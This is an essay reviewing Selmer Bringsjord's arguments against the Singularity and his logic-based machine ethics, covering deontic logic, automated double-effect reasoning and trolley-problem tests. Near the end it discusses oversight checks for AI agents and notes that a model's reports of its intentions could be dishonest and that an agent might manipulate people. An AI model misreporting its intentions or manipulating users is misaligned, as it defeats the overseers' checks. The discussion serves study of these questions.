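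The empiricist standard excludes every forecast, even an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in 2090, because nobody can perceive an event that has not happened. The chapter seems to apply the standard more loosely to the past, since it credits the philosopher Richard Swinburne with "a formidable empiricist argument" for the Incarnation, which nobody alive has witnessed. If indirect evidence can support a miracle, past progress in AI should be allowed as evidence for S.

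Realistically, then, a forecast of new technology can qualify only under weak rationalism. That standard is more lenient than it looks. Suppose an argument has three premises, each 60% probable given the ones before it. The chance that all three hold is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Each premise would need a probability of about 79% for the argument to make its conclusion more likely than not. Bringsjord and his co-authors could have made this point, since three premises that are each slightly more likely than not are too weak to support belief in S.

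Someone can also lack good grounds for a belief without being a fideist. A commenter called Normal_Anomaly made a similar objection to an early abstract of the chapter, under jfm's LessWrong post *Charlie Stross* (2011). The commenter wrote that people who think they have enough evidence for the Singularity are at worst wrong, whereas a fideist thinks that evidence is unnecessary. This seems right. A mathematician who publishes a faulty proof believes the theorem on bad grounds, but she does not think people should believe theorems without proof.

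In the Mind Matters interview, Bringsjord suggested a better sign of fideism, the refusal to consider that something can't be done, however often people have tried and failed. That is a kind of faith, but the accusation applies to particular people and does not follow from a flaw in their argument.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The argument under attack goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The first would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a stricter form in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses AI for machine intelligence at human level or above, AI+ for a machine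 more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. In the chapter the argument runs:

- **P1.** There will be AI, created by humans.
- **P2.** If there is AI, there will be AI+, created by AI.
- **P3.** If there is AI+, there will be AI++, created by AI+.
- Therefore, there will be AI++.

The chapter treats this conclusion as equivalent to S, although only S has a deadline. Chalmers's own version has looser dates than S, since he expects AI "within centuries" and allows decades for each later step. He also adds "absent defeaters", meaning that a disaster, or a decision not to build such machines, could stop the process. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, so he did not clearly believe S.

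Chalmers gives two arguments for P1. The first is that the brain is a machine, that we will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. For P2, he argues that programmers can usually improve a program or a learning method soon after it first works.

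P3 rests on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He admits this may fail. If a 10% gain in one generation led to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain would be only about 21%.

Some sceptics focus on growth assumptions of this kind and argue that improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Their objection applies even if human minds are ordinary computers, whereas Bringsjord's main doubts are about what minds and machines are.

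### Is human-level AI certain, or even probable?

Bringsjord and his co-authors direct most of their criticism at P1. They first show that P1 is not certain, using infinite-time Turing machines, which the logicians Joel David Hamkins and Andy Lewis studied in 2000. These idealised computers can complete infinitely many steps and then carry on, and so are capable of hypercomputation. If people are machines of this kind, AI consists of ordinary Turing machines, and people create AI by a Turing-computable process, then AI could never reach the human level. These three assumptions are consistent, so P1 cannot be a truth of logic or mathematics.

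The proof works, but it establishes very little. One could show in the same way that tomorrow's sunrise is not a truth of logic, by telling a consistent story in which the Sun explodes tonight. Chalmers never said that P1 was certain, and he listed conditions under which it would fail.

The next step is more important to the argument. According to the chapter, the same reasoning shows that none of the three premises is beyond reasonable doubt, because one can reasonably doubt that people who believe in hypercomputing minds are wrong. This step depends on how seriously one takes the case for such minds, which has the weaknesses described in the previous section.

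Michael Anissimov, in a reply printed with the chapter, found no basis for the supposition. He argued that decades of cognitive science support treating the mind as a collection of algorithms, that a Turing machine can run any algorithm, and that earlier beliefs in a special human ingredient had turned out to be false. Bringsjord would say that the first claim begs the question. It does if Anissimov means it as a proof, but it is reasonable as a judgement about where the evidence points, and the chapter supplies little evidence against it. P1 could also still be probable even if there is reasonable doubt about it.

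The chapter also gives "out-of-the-armchair" reasons, drawn from observation. It says that a sharp toddler communicates in natural language far better than any machine that tries to. It adds that no machine in 2012 could write a program to compute a function on the natural numbers from its mathematical definition, even for the simple functions that beginners learn to program.

Computers now do better in both comparisons. No toddler could match GPT-4.5's performance in the 2025 Turing Test experiment. Language models now write the programs from an introductory course in seconds when given only the definition, and professional programmers give them much larger jobs. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who introduced the word "singularity" in this sense in 1983, had already doubted the programming example in his reply to the chapter, because it sounded to him like something the computers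 of 2012 could do about as well as people.

Read literally, the programming test requires a program for an arbitrary function, and no Turing machine could pass it because some functions, such as the busy beaver function, have no program. A Turing machine still could not pass if the test were restricted to functions that have one. Take any program M, and let f(n) be 1 for every n if M eventually halts and 0 for every n if M runs forever. One of two trivial programs computes f, but a machine that always picked the right one would have solved the halting problem. Nobody has shown that people can pass this version either. The fair version uses students' exercises, and machines now pass it.

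Bringsjord also set a more demanding test in the Mind Matters interview. He challenged anyone who thought that mathematicians' work on infinite sets was algorithmic to show him the algorithm, so that AI systems could contribute to the formal sciences alongside people. He said that AI systems had never made such contributions, but they have since proved open conjectures in research mathematics.

He might answer that such systems produce correct results without reasoning properly. A slide on the website of IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, is headed "GPT-4 Can't Reason (Validly)" and cites Selmer Bringsjord's conference talks for examples. It was made by Motalen, the company where Alexander Bringsjord worked when the chapter came out. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its mistakes are weak evidence about later systems. A proof that a computer has checked line by line is valid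 even if the model that wrote it makes mistakes elsewhere.

These results do not establish P1, because a machine could converse, program and prove theorems and still fall short of people elsewhere. But they do change what the chapter's evidence supports. In their 2011 abstract, Bringsjord and Bringsjord counted the toddler's superiority as evidence against S, not just as a lack of support for it. If a machine's failure at conversation counted against S, its later success should count in favour of it.

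Bringsjord and his co-authors go on to argue that P1 to P3 are not even probable. Their evidence is that AI began with Aristotle's logic over two thousand years ago and hardware now moves information far faster than the brain does, yet machines at the time of writing could not program as well as a mediocre novice. They concede that this "isn't much of an argument". It was reasonable evidence against confident dates, and Chalmers had drawn a similar lesson, writing that the failure of earlier predictions should lead people to revise their beliefs significantly. But it relied mainly on the comparison with a novice programmer, which is now out of date. They also don't answer Chalmers's arguments from brain simulation and evolution, which are the grounds he gives for P1, so they have not shown that he lacks grounds.

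### What would make a machine more intelligent?

The next argument is more philosophical, and new software does not directly refute it. Anyone who says that AI+ will probably arrive is saying that its level of intelligence will exceed that of human intelligence (HI), or L(HI) < L(AI+) in the chapter's notation. Bringsjord and his co-authors insist that such a person must know what the difference consists in. They report searching believers' writings "for even an atom of an account" and finding nothing.

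Bringsjord and his co-authors anticipate the reply that AI+ would play better chess than people, solve harder logic problems and get higher scores on intelligence tests. They dismiss this as mere speed. They say we already know an algorithm for perfect chess, so aliens who ran it on faster hardware would not impress us much. Bringsjord took the same view in the interview, saying that nobody thinks less of Proust for taking a long time over a sentence. In the chapter, the only difference he and his co-authors accept is in the functions that people and machines can compute.

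No ordinary computer could meet that demand, however capable it became, because every general-purpose computer with enough memory can compute the same functions as a Turing machine. For the sake of argument, the chapter assumes at this point that humans are biological computing machines. If they are also at the Turing level, AI+ cannot exceed them by this measure. But the measure would also rank Einstein no higher than a schoolchild with unlimited paper and patience, so it does not capture intelligence as most people understand it.

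The chess example has a second problem. As with Go, the perfect algorithm is an exhaustive search that no physical computer could finish. A program that plays superbly in a few minutes therefore uses a better method of choosing which moves to examine, rather than running the exhaustive search faster. Finding better methods under a time limit is a large part of what people call intelligence. Chalmers agrees that speed alone is not enough, but it does not follow that every improvement in performance is an improvement in speed.

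In the article that the chapter criticises, Chalmers restates his argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument requires a capacity G, such as programming ability, where an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with more G. It also requires a capacity H that people care about, such as skill at some kind of reasoning, which rises when G rises enough. If people can build a system that exceeds them in G, then both G and H will grow from one generation to the next. Each capacity can be tested, so recent progress in programming is relevant to P2 as well as P1, though it does not show that the gains will stay proportionate.

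Vinge's reply gave a simpler account. He agreed that running the software of 2012 very fast would not produce a superhuman mind, but proposed imagining a machine that passes a demanding Turing Test and then running it much faster. He called this "weak superhumanity" because he expected true superintelligence to involve much more. Weak superhumanity gives believers in the Singularity a goal as definite as the Turing Test. A machine that could do a century of a good scientist's work in one afternoon would also change the world, even if none of its thoughts went beyond the scientist's.

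The demand for an account still has some force against people who talk as if intelligence were a single quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the idea that every system can be ranked on one line of intelligence, and points out that without such an ordering there is no quantity of intelligence to grow exponentially. A machine might be far better than people at mathematics but worse at judging whom to trust, and then L(HI) < L(AI+) has no clear meaning. Chalmers's version with G and H avoids this problem, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that there will be an explosion in abilities that rise together with G.

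Much of the argument depends on what the word "Singularity" means. In a footnote to the chapter, Bringsjord and his co-authors imagine machines that break into all the digital information on the planet and use it to do unprecedented things, such as preventing crimes before they happen. They allow that this may even be likely, but deny that it would be the Singularity, because the machines would have no fundamentally new functions. Yet such machines would certainly make rational people change their behaviour, which was the chapter's own test of a weighty event. Bringsjord also does not think machines must be superintelligent to be dangerous. In the interview, he said he was concerned about handing more control even to less capable machines.

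### Whether a machine can create something beyond a machine

In a companion paper, *Belief in the Singularity is Logically Brittle* (2012), Bringsjord made the stronger claim that one of the premises must be false. As Chalmers summarises it in *The Singularity: A Reply*, the paper's main argument is that machines at the Turing level can never create machines above it, so a series that starts with ordinary AI can never reach AI++. A secondary argument is that humans are above the Turing level and AI is not, so AI can never match humans.

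Bringsjord repeated the main argument in the Mind Matters interview, where he called the Singularity "a mathematical impossibility" and said that Kurt Gödel had thought so too. The claim of impossibility goes well beyond the fideism chapter, where he complains that supporters of S lack evidence. He would not need to make that complaint if he had a disproof of S.

Chalmers replies first that superintelligence does not require machines above the Turing level. If human minds are Turing machines, then so are the minds of mice, and Turing machines can differ in intelligence as much as a mouse and Einstein do. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is close to the most intelligent that a Turing machine can be. This reply is enough to defeat the main argument, because Good and Chalmers meant intelligence in the ordinary sense, not a position in the hierarchy of computing machines.

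The second reply concerns the word "create". Bringsjord called it an elementary fact that a machine at one level cannot create one at another, but the theorems about computability show only that a Turing machine cannot compute an uncomputable function by processing symbols. They do not limit what it can build if it has robot arms. If physics allows a device that goes beyond Turing machines, an ordinary computer could print the blueprint, which is a finite string of symbols, and direct the assembly.

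Chalmers objects to the secondary argument. He sees little reason to place humans above the Turing level, because he thinks arguments from Gödel's theorems fail. He adds that if humans are above it, there is little reason to confine AI below it, because human minds would then depend on natural processes that no Turing machine can reproduce, and engineers might learn to use those processes in a machine.

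That last objection depends on minds being part of nature, which Bringsjord denies. In the interview, he said he is not a materialist and sided with Descartes and Gödel. He reported Gödel's opinion that the brain is probably a finite digital computer, and asked why anyone should think a person is identical to their brain. If the mind is immaterial, engineers may have no process to copy.

Chalmers had considered this position in 2010 and conceded that the question was not entirely settled. But because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone, the immaterial mind would block the argument from brain simulation only if it changed what the brain does in ways that no simulation could reproduce. Chalmers saw little evidence for that, and Bringsjord's remark about Gödel does not help, because another computer can simulate a brain that works as a finite digital computer.

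## Engineering ethically correct robots with deontic logic

Bringsjord doubts that superintelligent machines are coming, but he has long thought that ordinary ones could do great harm. In *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord (2006) expected robots to be used on battlefields, in hospitals and in law enforcement, and warned that if they behave immorally, "we are killed, or worse".

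His remedy is the ethically correct robot, which acts only after proving that the action is permissible under a stated ethical code. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) explained how to build one with deontic logic, a formal logic with operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. They prefer proof to testing because a robot that does well in every trial can still behave badly in the next situation. They add that logic suits ethics because ethicists already work by stating principles and arguing from them.

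### From an ethical code to a proof

The method has four steps:

1. People choose an ethical code. They may combine theories, for instance by setting doses of painkillers on utilitarian grounds while applying fixed duties to mercy killing.
2. Logicians translate the code into formulas. They add general truths, such as how moments of time are ordered, and facts about the robot's surroundings, such as the floor plan of a hospital.
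3. Before each significant action, a theorem prover looks for a proof that the action is at least permissible. The proofs follow the patterns of argument that mathematicians use, so that overseers can read them.
4. If the prover reaches no verdict, the robot stops and consults human overseers, who work through the case with reasoning software of their own.

The resulting robot must take only permissible actions, and it must perform every relevant action that is obligatory for it, except where the available actions tie or conflict. Without the second condition, a robot that never did anything might count as ethically correct. Step 4 is in tension with that condition, because a nursing robot that stops and waits for its overseers may be withholding treatment that its code requires.

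### Choosing a logic

The simplest option is standard deontic logic, which adds one operator to ordinary logic. ○P means that P ought to be the case. The other two notions follow from it, since P is forbidden if ○¬P, and permitted if ¬○¬P. Two of the axioms matter here:

- A2: ○(P → Q) → (○P → ○Q)
- A3: ○P → ¬○¬P

A3 rules out conflicting obligations. If P ought to be the case, then its opposite is not obligatory as well.

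In 1963 Bringsjord's later supervisor, Roderick Chisholm, described a kind of situation that this logic cannot handle. In the version that Bringsjord and colleagues give, *s* stands for "Jones performs life-saving surgery" and *t* for "Jones tells the patient that he is going to perform it":

1. ○*s*. Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. ○(*s* → *t*). It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient.
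3. ¬*s* → ○¬*t*. If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬*s*. Jones does not perform it.

All four statements could easily be true together in a real hospital. But A2 and line 2 give ○*s* → ○*t*, which with line 1 gives ○*t*. Lines 3 and 4 give ○¬*t*. By A3, ○*t* implies ¬○¬*t*, which contradicts ○¬*t*. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that reasoned this way could prove any action permissible once somebody had neglected a duty like Jones's.

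The 2006 paper does not use standard deontic logic for its own example, but for a different reason: ○P does not specify who ought to bring P about. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore used a logic devised by John Horty and axiomatised by Murakami, in which ⊙ₐP means that agent *a* ought to see to it that P, and ΔₐP means that *a* does see to it. They did not resolve cases like Chisholm's. Their two conditions describe robots that never break a duty, but these robots will have to work with people who sometimes break theirs.

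Translation is a further difficulty. Isaac Asimov's First Law says that a robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Bringsjord and colleagues sketch the sort of formula it would need:

∀x∀y∀p((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → ⊙ₓ¬p))

They point out that this already requires a more expressive logic than the one in their example. The formula also shows how easily a translation can go wrong, because read literally, it obliges every robot to prevent every injury to anyone anywhere, including a surgeon's incision.

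### Two robots in intensive care

The example is set in an intensive care unit in an imagined 2020. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. Robot R2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs a very costly drug. R1 could switch off the life support without authorisation, which would provide organs for five people who will otherwise die fairly soon. R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money.

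Four ethical codes are candidates for governing the robots:

| Code | What it requires | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ought to end the life support | No |
| O | R2 ought not to delay the drug | No |
| J* | Everything in J, and R2 ought to delay the drug | No |
| O* | Everything in O, and R1 ought not to end the life support | Yes |

Bringsjord and colleagues rank the possible outcomes from best to worst. In the best (+!!), both patients receive their care. Delaying the drug alone is bad (−), ending life support alone is worse (−!), and doing both is worst (−!!). They then check whether they can prove +!! from each code, assuming the robots carry out their obligations.

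Only O* passes. It contains O, so R2 supplies the drug, and it forbids R1 from ending the life support. Together, these two facts imply +!!. Code O alone is not enough because it does not determine what R1 will do.

The proof is sound, but much of the ethical judgement is made in marking the outcomes. The descriptions of the four outcomes leave out the five people waiting for organs. A utilitarian who counted them might give the highest mark to an outcome in which R1 kills its patient, and the same search would then favour a code that requires the killing. Overseers can use the logic to work out what a code leads to, but not to decide which code they should want.

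Bringsjord and colleagues accept this. They express no preference among ethical theories and leave the choice to human overseers, who they hope would insist on O*. Bringsjord has been less neutral elsewhere. In 2016 he and Atriya Sen argued that nobody could build an ethically correct self-driving car on utilitarian principles, because a car that always had to produce the most good would have no time to take its passengers anywhere.

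### Intentions and the trolley problem

The hospital codes cover only what the robots do, but many moral rules also depend on why someone does it. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) formalised one such rule, which governs actions with both good and bad effects. They used the deontic cognitive event calculus, the logic behind the robots that took the self-consciousness test.

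Besides mental states and obligations, the calculus represents what holds at each moment and what events change. Its operators take a time as an argument, so **K**(*a*, *t*, φ) means that agent *a* knows φ at time *t*. Its obligation operator also refers to a situation, so Jones's duty not to mislead the patient can apply specifically to the situation in which he does not operate. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that this version of the operator blocks the standard list of contradictions.

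In a proof about what someone believes or knows, swapping two names for the same thing can produce a contradiction. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer. The owner is Moe, but she does not know that Moe is the killer. A program that replaces "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" will derive that she does know it. The laboratory's theorem prover, ShadowProver, avoids this by replacing each statement about a mental state with a single opaque symbol while an ordinary prover works on the rest. It then restores the statements and applies the rules for mental states, repeating both stages until it finds a proof or exhausts the search.

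Under the doctrine of double effect, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state it, an action is allowed if:

1. it is not forbidden in itself;
2. its net benefit exceeds some positive threshold;
3. the agent intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones;
4. the bad effects are not a means to the good ones;
5. the agent would rather not be in a situation that requires the action, if it has bad effects.

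They left clause 5 out of the computer version because reasoning about what an agent would prefer in other circumstances is hard to automate.

They tested the rest on two versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for two people. In one version, the agent can switch it to another track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can stop it by pushing one person in front of it, which kills that person. Each death has a value of −1 and the threshold is 0.5, so both actions satisfy clause 2. The researchers gave the agent an obligation to save the two people, and a rule of the calculus turned that obligation into an intention.

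The software checks clause 4 by removing everything involved in the bad effect from its description of the world and testing whether the good effect still occurs. Switching the trolley still saves the two when the person on the other track is removed, so that person's death is only a side effect. If the person to be pushed is removed, nothing stops the trolley, so that death is a means.

| | Switching | Pushing |
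|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the description | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Check of clause 4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Verdict | Allowed | Not allowed |

Checking clauses 1 and 3 took another 0.57 seconds for both cases together. The verdicts match the pattern in human judgements that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wanted to reproduce. Both cite a 2007 study by Marc Hauser and colleagues, in which people's choices followed the doctrine regardless of their ethical views.

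One reason to choose this rule is that it avoids having to settle which ethical theory is right. But the paper also mentions an experiment in which Bertram Malle and colleagues found that people judge a robot in such a dilemma differently from a human. A robot that copied human choices perfectly might therefore still do what people think a robot should not do.

The test for a means is also unreliable outside these cases. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call it "far from perfect" and note that it becomes counterintuitive when the two effects involve the same object. This could matter a good deal in a hospital, where a robot might be able to cure a patient with a painful injection. The pain is a side effect, but if the software removes the patient from its description, the cure disappears too. The test would therefore class the pain as a means to the cure, and the robot would have to withhold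 the injection.

### Time and perception

Simulating the switch took 1.1 seconds, during which a car on a motorway travels more than 30 metres. The trolley description was also tiny compared with a realistic ethical code and its background facts, which Bringsjord and colleagues expected in 2006 to need up to four million formulas. They pointed to systems that already reasoned over sets of that size.

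Faster computers help, but they don't remove the main obstacle: the calculus contains first-order logic, and no algorithm can always determine whether a first-order formula follows from others. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but otherwise it may never end. A robot therefore needs a time limit and a safe default, and in a moving car it isn't obvious what the default should be. In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) concluded that logics for ethics need new methods of automation, and sketched part of one. The outlook in the 2017 paper was cautiously optimistic, because people who verify software face the same limit and still get useful results.

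Perception is a more serious problem, since a valid proof can reach a false conclusion if its premises are false. In the trolley simulation, the researchers supplied the position of every person, but a real robot has to work this out from its sensors. Under the calculus's rules, an agent knows whatever it perceives, and whatever it knows is true, so every perception is treated as accurate. If the robot mistakes a child for a shadow in a camera image and records this as a perception, it can prove that driving forward is permissible.

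The 2017 formalisation had no way of handling uncertainty. *Strength Factors* (2017), by the same two researchers, began to supply one for this family of logics. The RAIR Lab later published work on ethical reasoning under uncertainty and on settling disagreements between symbolic and neural-network arguments in self-driving cars. In 2021 Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Michael Giancola proposed an AI system that weighs conflicting reports from several agents over time and gives people a recommendation with its justification. This would help if one sensor reported a child and another a shadow, but not if every sensor made the same mistake, because there would be no conflict to resolve.

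### Neural networks and codes in English

The laboratory's logical approach had critics from the start. Bill Hibbard, whose own paper the symposium had rejected, complained in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that nearly all the contributions on implementing ethics relied on logic. He thought they should at least have considered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Developers now use reinforcement learning to shape the behaviour of language models, so he was right about its importance.

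Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose a separate layer that checks the decisions of another system, which could be a neural network, so the whole machine need not run on logic. But the layer needs information about what that system intends and what that system takes to be forbidden. They illustrate this with two self-driving cars that must hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, and an observer could not tell them apart, but one has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with the doctrine.

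A language model does not come with a list of its intentions. It can describe them, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had already noted that a check based on such descriptions would depend on the system's honesty. Interpretability research might eventually identify the model's intentions, but until it does, this layer cannot certify a language model under the doctrine of double effect.

A simpler check in the robot's operating system is more practical. In 2015 Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argued that the ethical regulation of robots must be part of this software, through which other programs reach the hardware. A check there could refuse a forbidden command without any analysis of why a neural network issued it. This would suit an AI agent that moves money or deletes files, because a program can recognise those actions without examining how the agent chose them. It would do little about an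 agent that manipulates people in conversation, since nobody has a formula for identifying manipulative sentences.

In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues thought that machines would not be able to work directly with natural language for the foreseeable future, and therefore that nobody could simply give a robot its ethical code in English. Developers now do something close to that when they write rules of conduct in ordinary language and train a language model to follow them.

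The model differs from Bringsjord's robot in how people would know that it obeys its code. A company can test the model, but Bringsjord and colleagues considered that kind of evidence inadequate when lives are at stake. However, a model can apply a code written in English to situations that the code's writers never described, while a formal code does not cover actions that its vocabulary leaves out.

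### Dangerous machines and lethal robots

The 2006 paper partly answered the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had argued in 2000 that the only protection against certain dangerous technologies, including advanced robots, was to give them up. Bringsjord replied at more length in 2008, arguing that Joy's case about AI and robotics fails and objecting that it assumes people are software that could move from one body to another. He thought we should worry less about robots than about "what some of us may do with robots".

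Bringsjord later warned about the machines themselves, too. In *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, Bringsjord and Giancola (2019) stated as a general rule that any powerful, autonomous and intelligent agent is dangerous.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu had gone further in 2018, with a theorem that a machine that is both autonomous and creative is untrustworthy. They call a machine creative here if its actions surprise the agents around it, given what those agents believe. They treat its action as autonomous if predicting it would take an oracle, a device that answers questions no Turing machine can. Suppose an agent asks such a machine for help, and an ideal observer knows what both of them believe and want but has no oracle. The observer cannot rule out that the machine will choose to surprise the agent, and so does not trust the machine.

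They also ran small simulations in which one agent asked another to move a block. The observer trusted the second agent if it could prove that the agent would comply. When the researchers removed the premise that the second agent thought the move necessary, the observer could no longer prove this and so no longer trusted the agent.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu describe the theorem as naive, and its conclusion depends mostly on its definitions. If nobody without an oracle can predict a machine, and trust requires a proof, then distrust follows almost at once. People trust colleagues whose choices they could never compute, because those colleagues have been reliable before. Bringsjord could answer that a good record is just another series of successful trials, but then his standard would also rule out trusting most people.

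Despite these worries, he supports weapons that make ethical decisions. ExpertFile's *Could Smarter Guns Be the Key To Stopping Mass Shootings* quotes his proposal for guns that are "at once intelligent and ethically correct", which he thinks could end mass shootings. In a 2007 opinion piece, he argued for using sensors that see everything, automated reasoning, and autonomous robots able to kill to protect the public from terrorism.

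Such robots would be powerful, autonomous and intelligent, which makes them dangerous by Bringsjord's own later rule. He would use logic to constrain them, and the 2006 paper says that an ethical code for war must forbid harm to non-combatants except perhaps in very special cases. But a robot can prove that it may shoot a terrorist without proving that the person in front of it is a terrorist. The government that owns the robots would also choose their ethical code, so the scheme depends on the people Bringsjord told Joy's readers to worry about.
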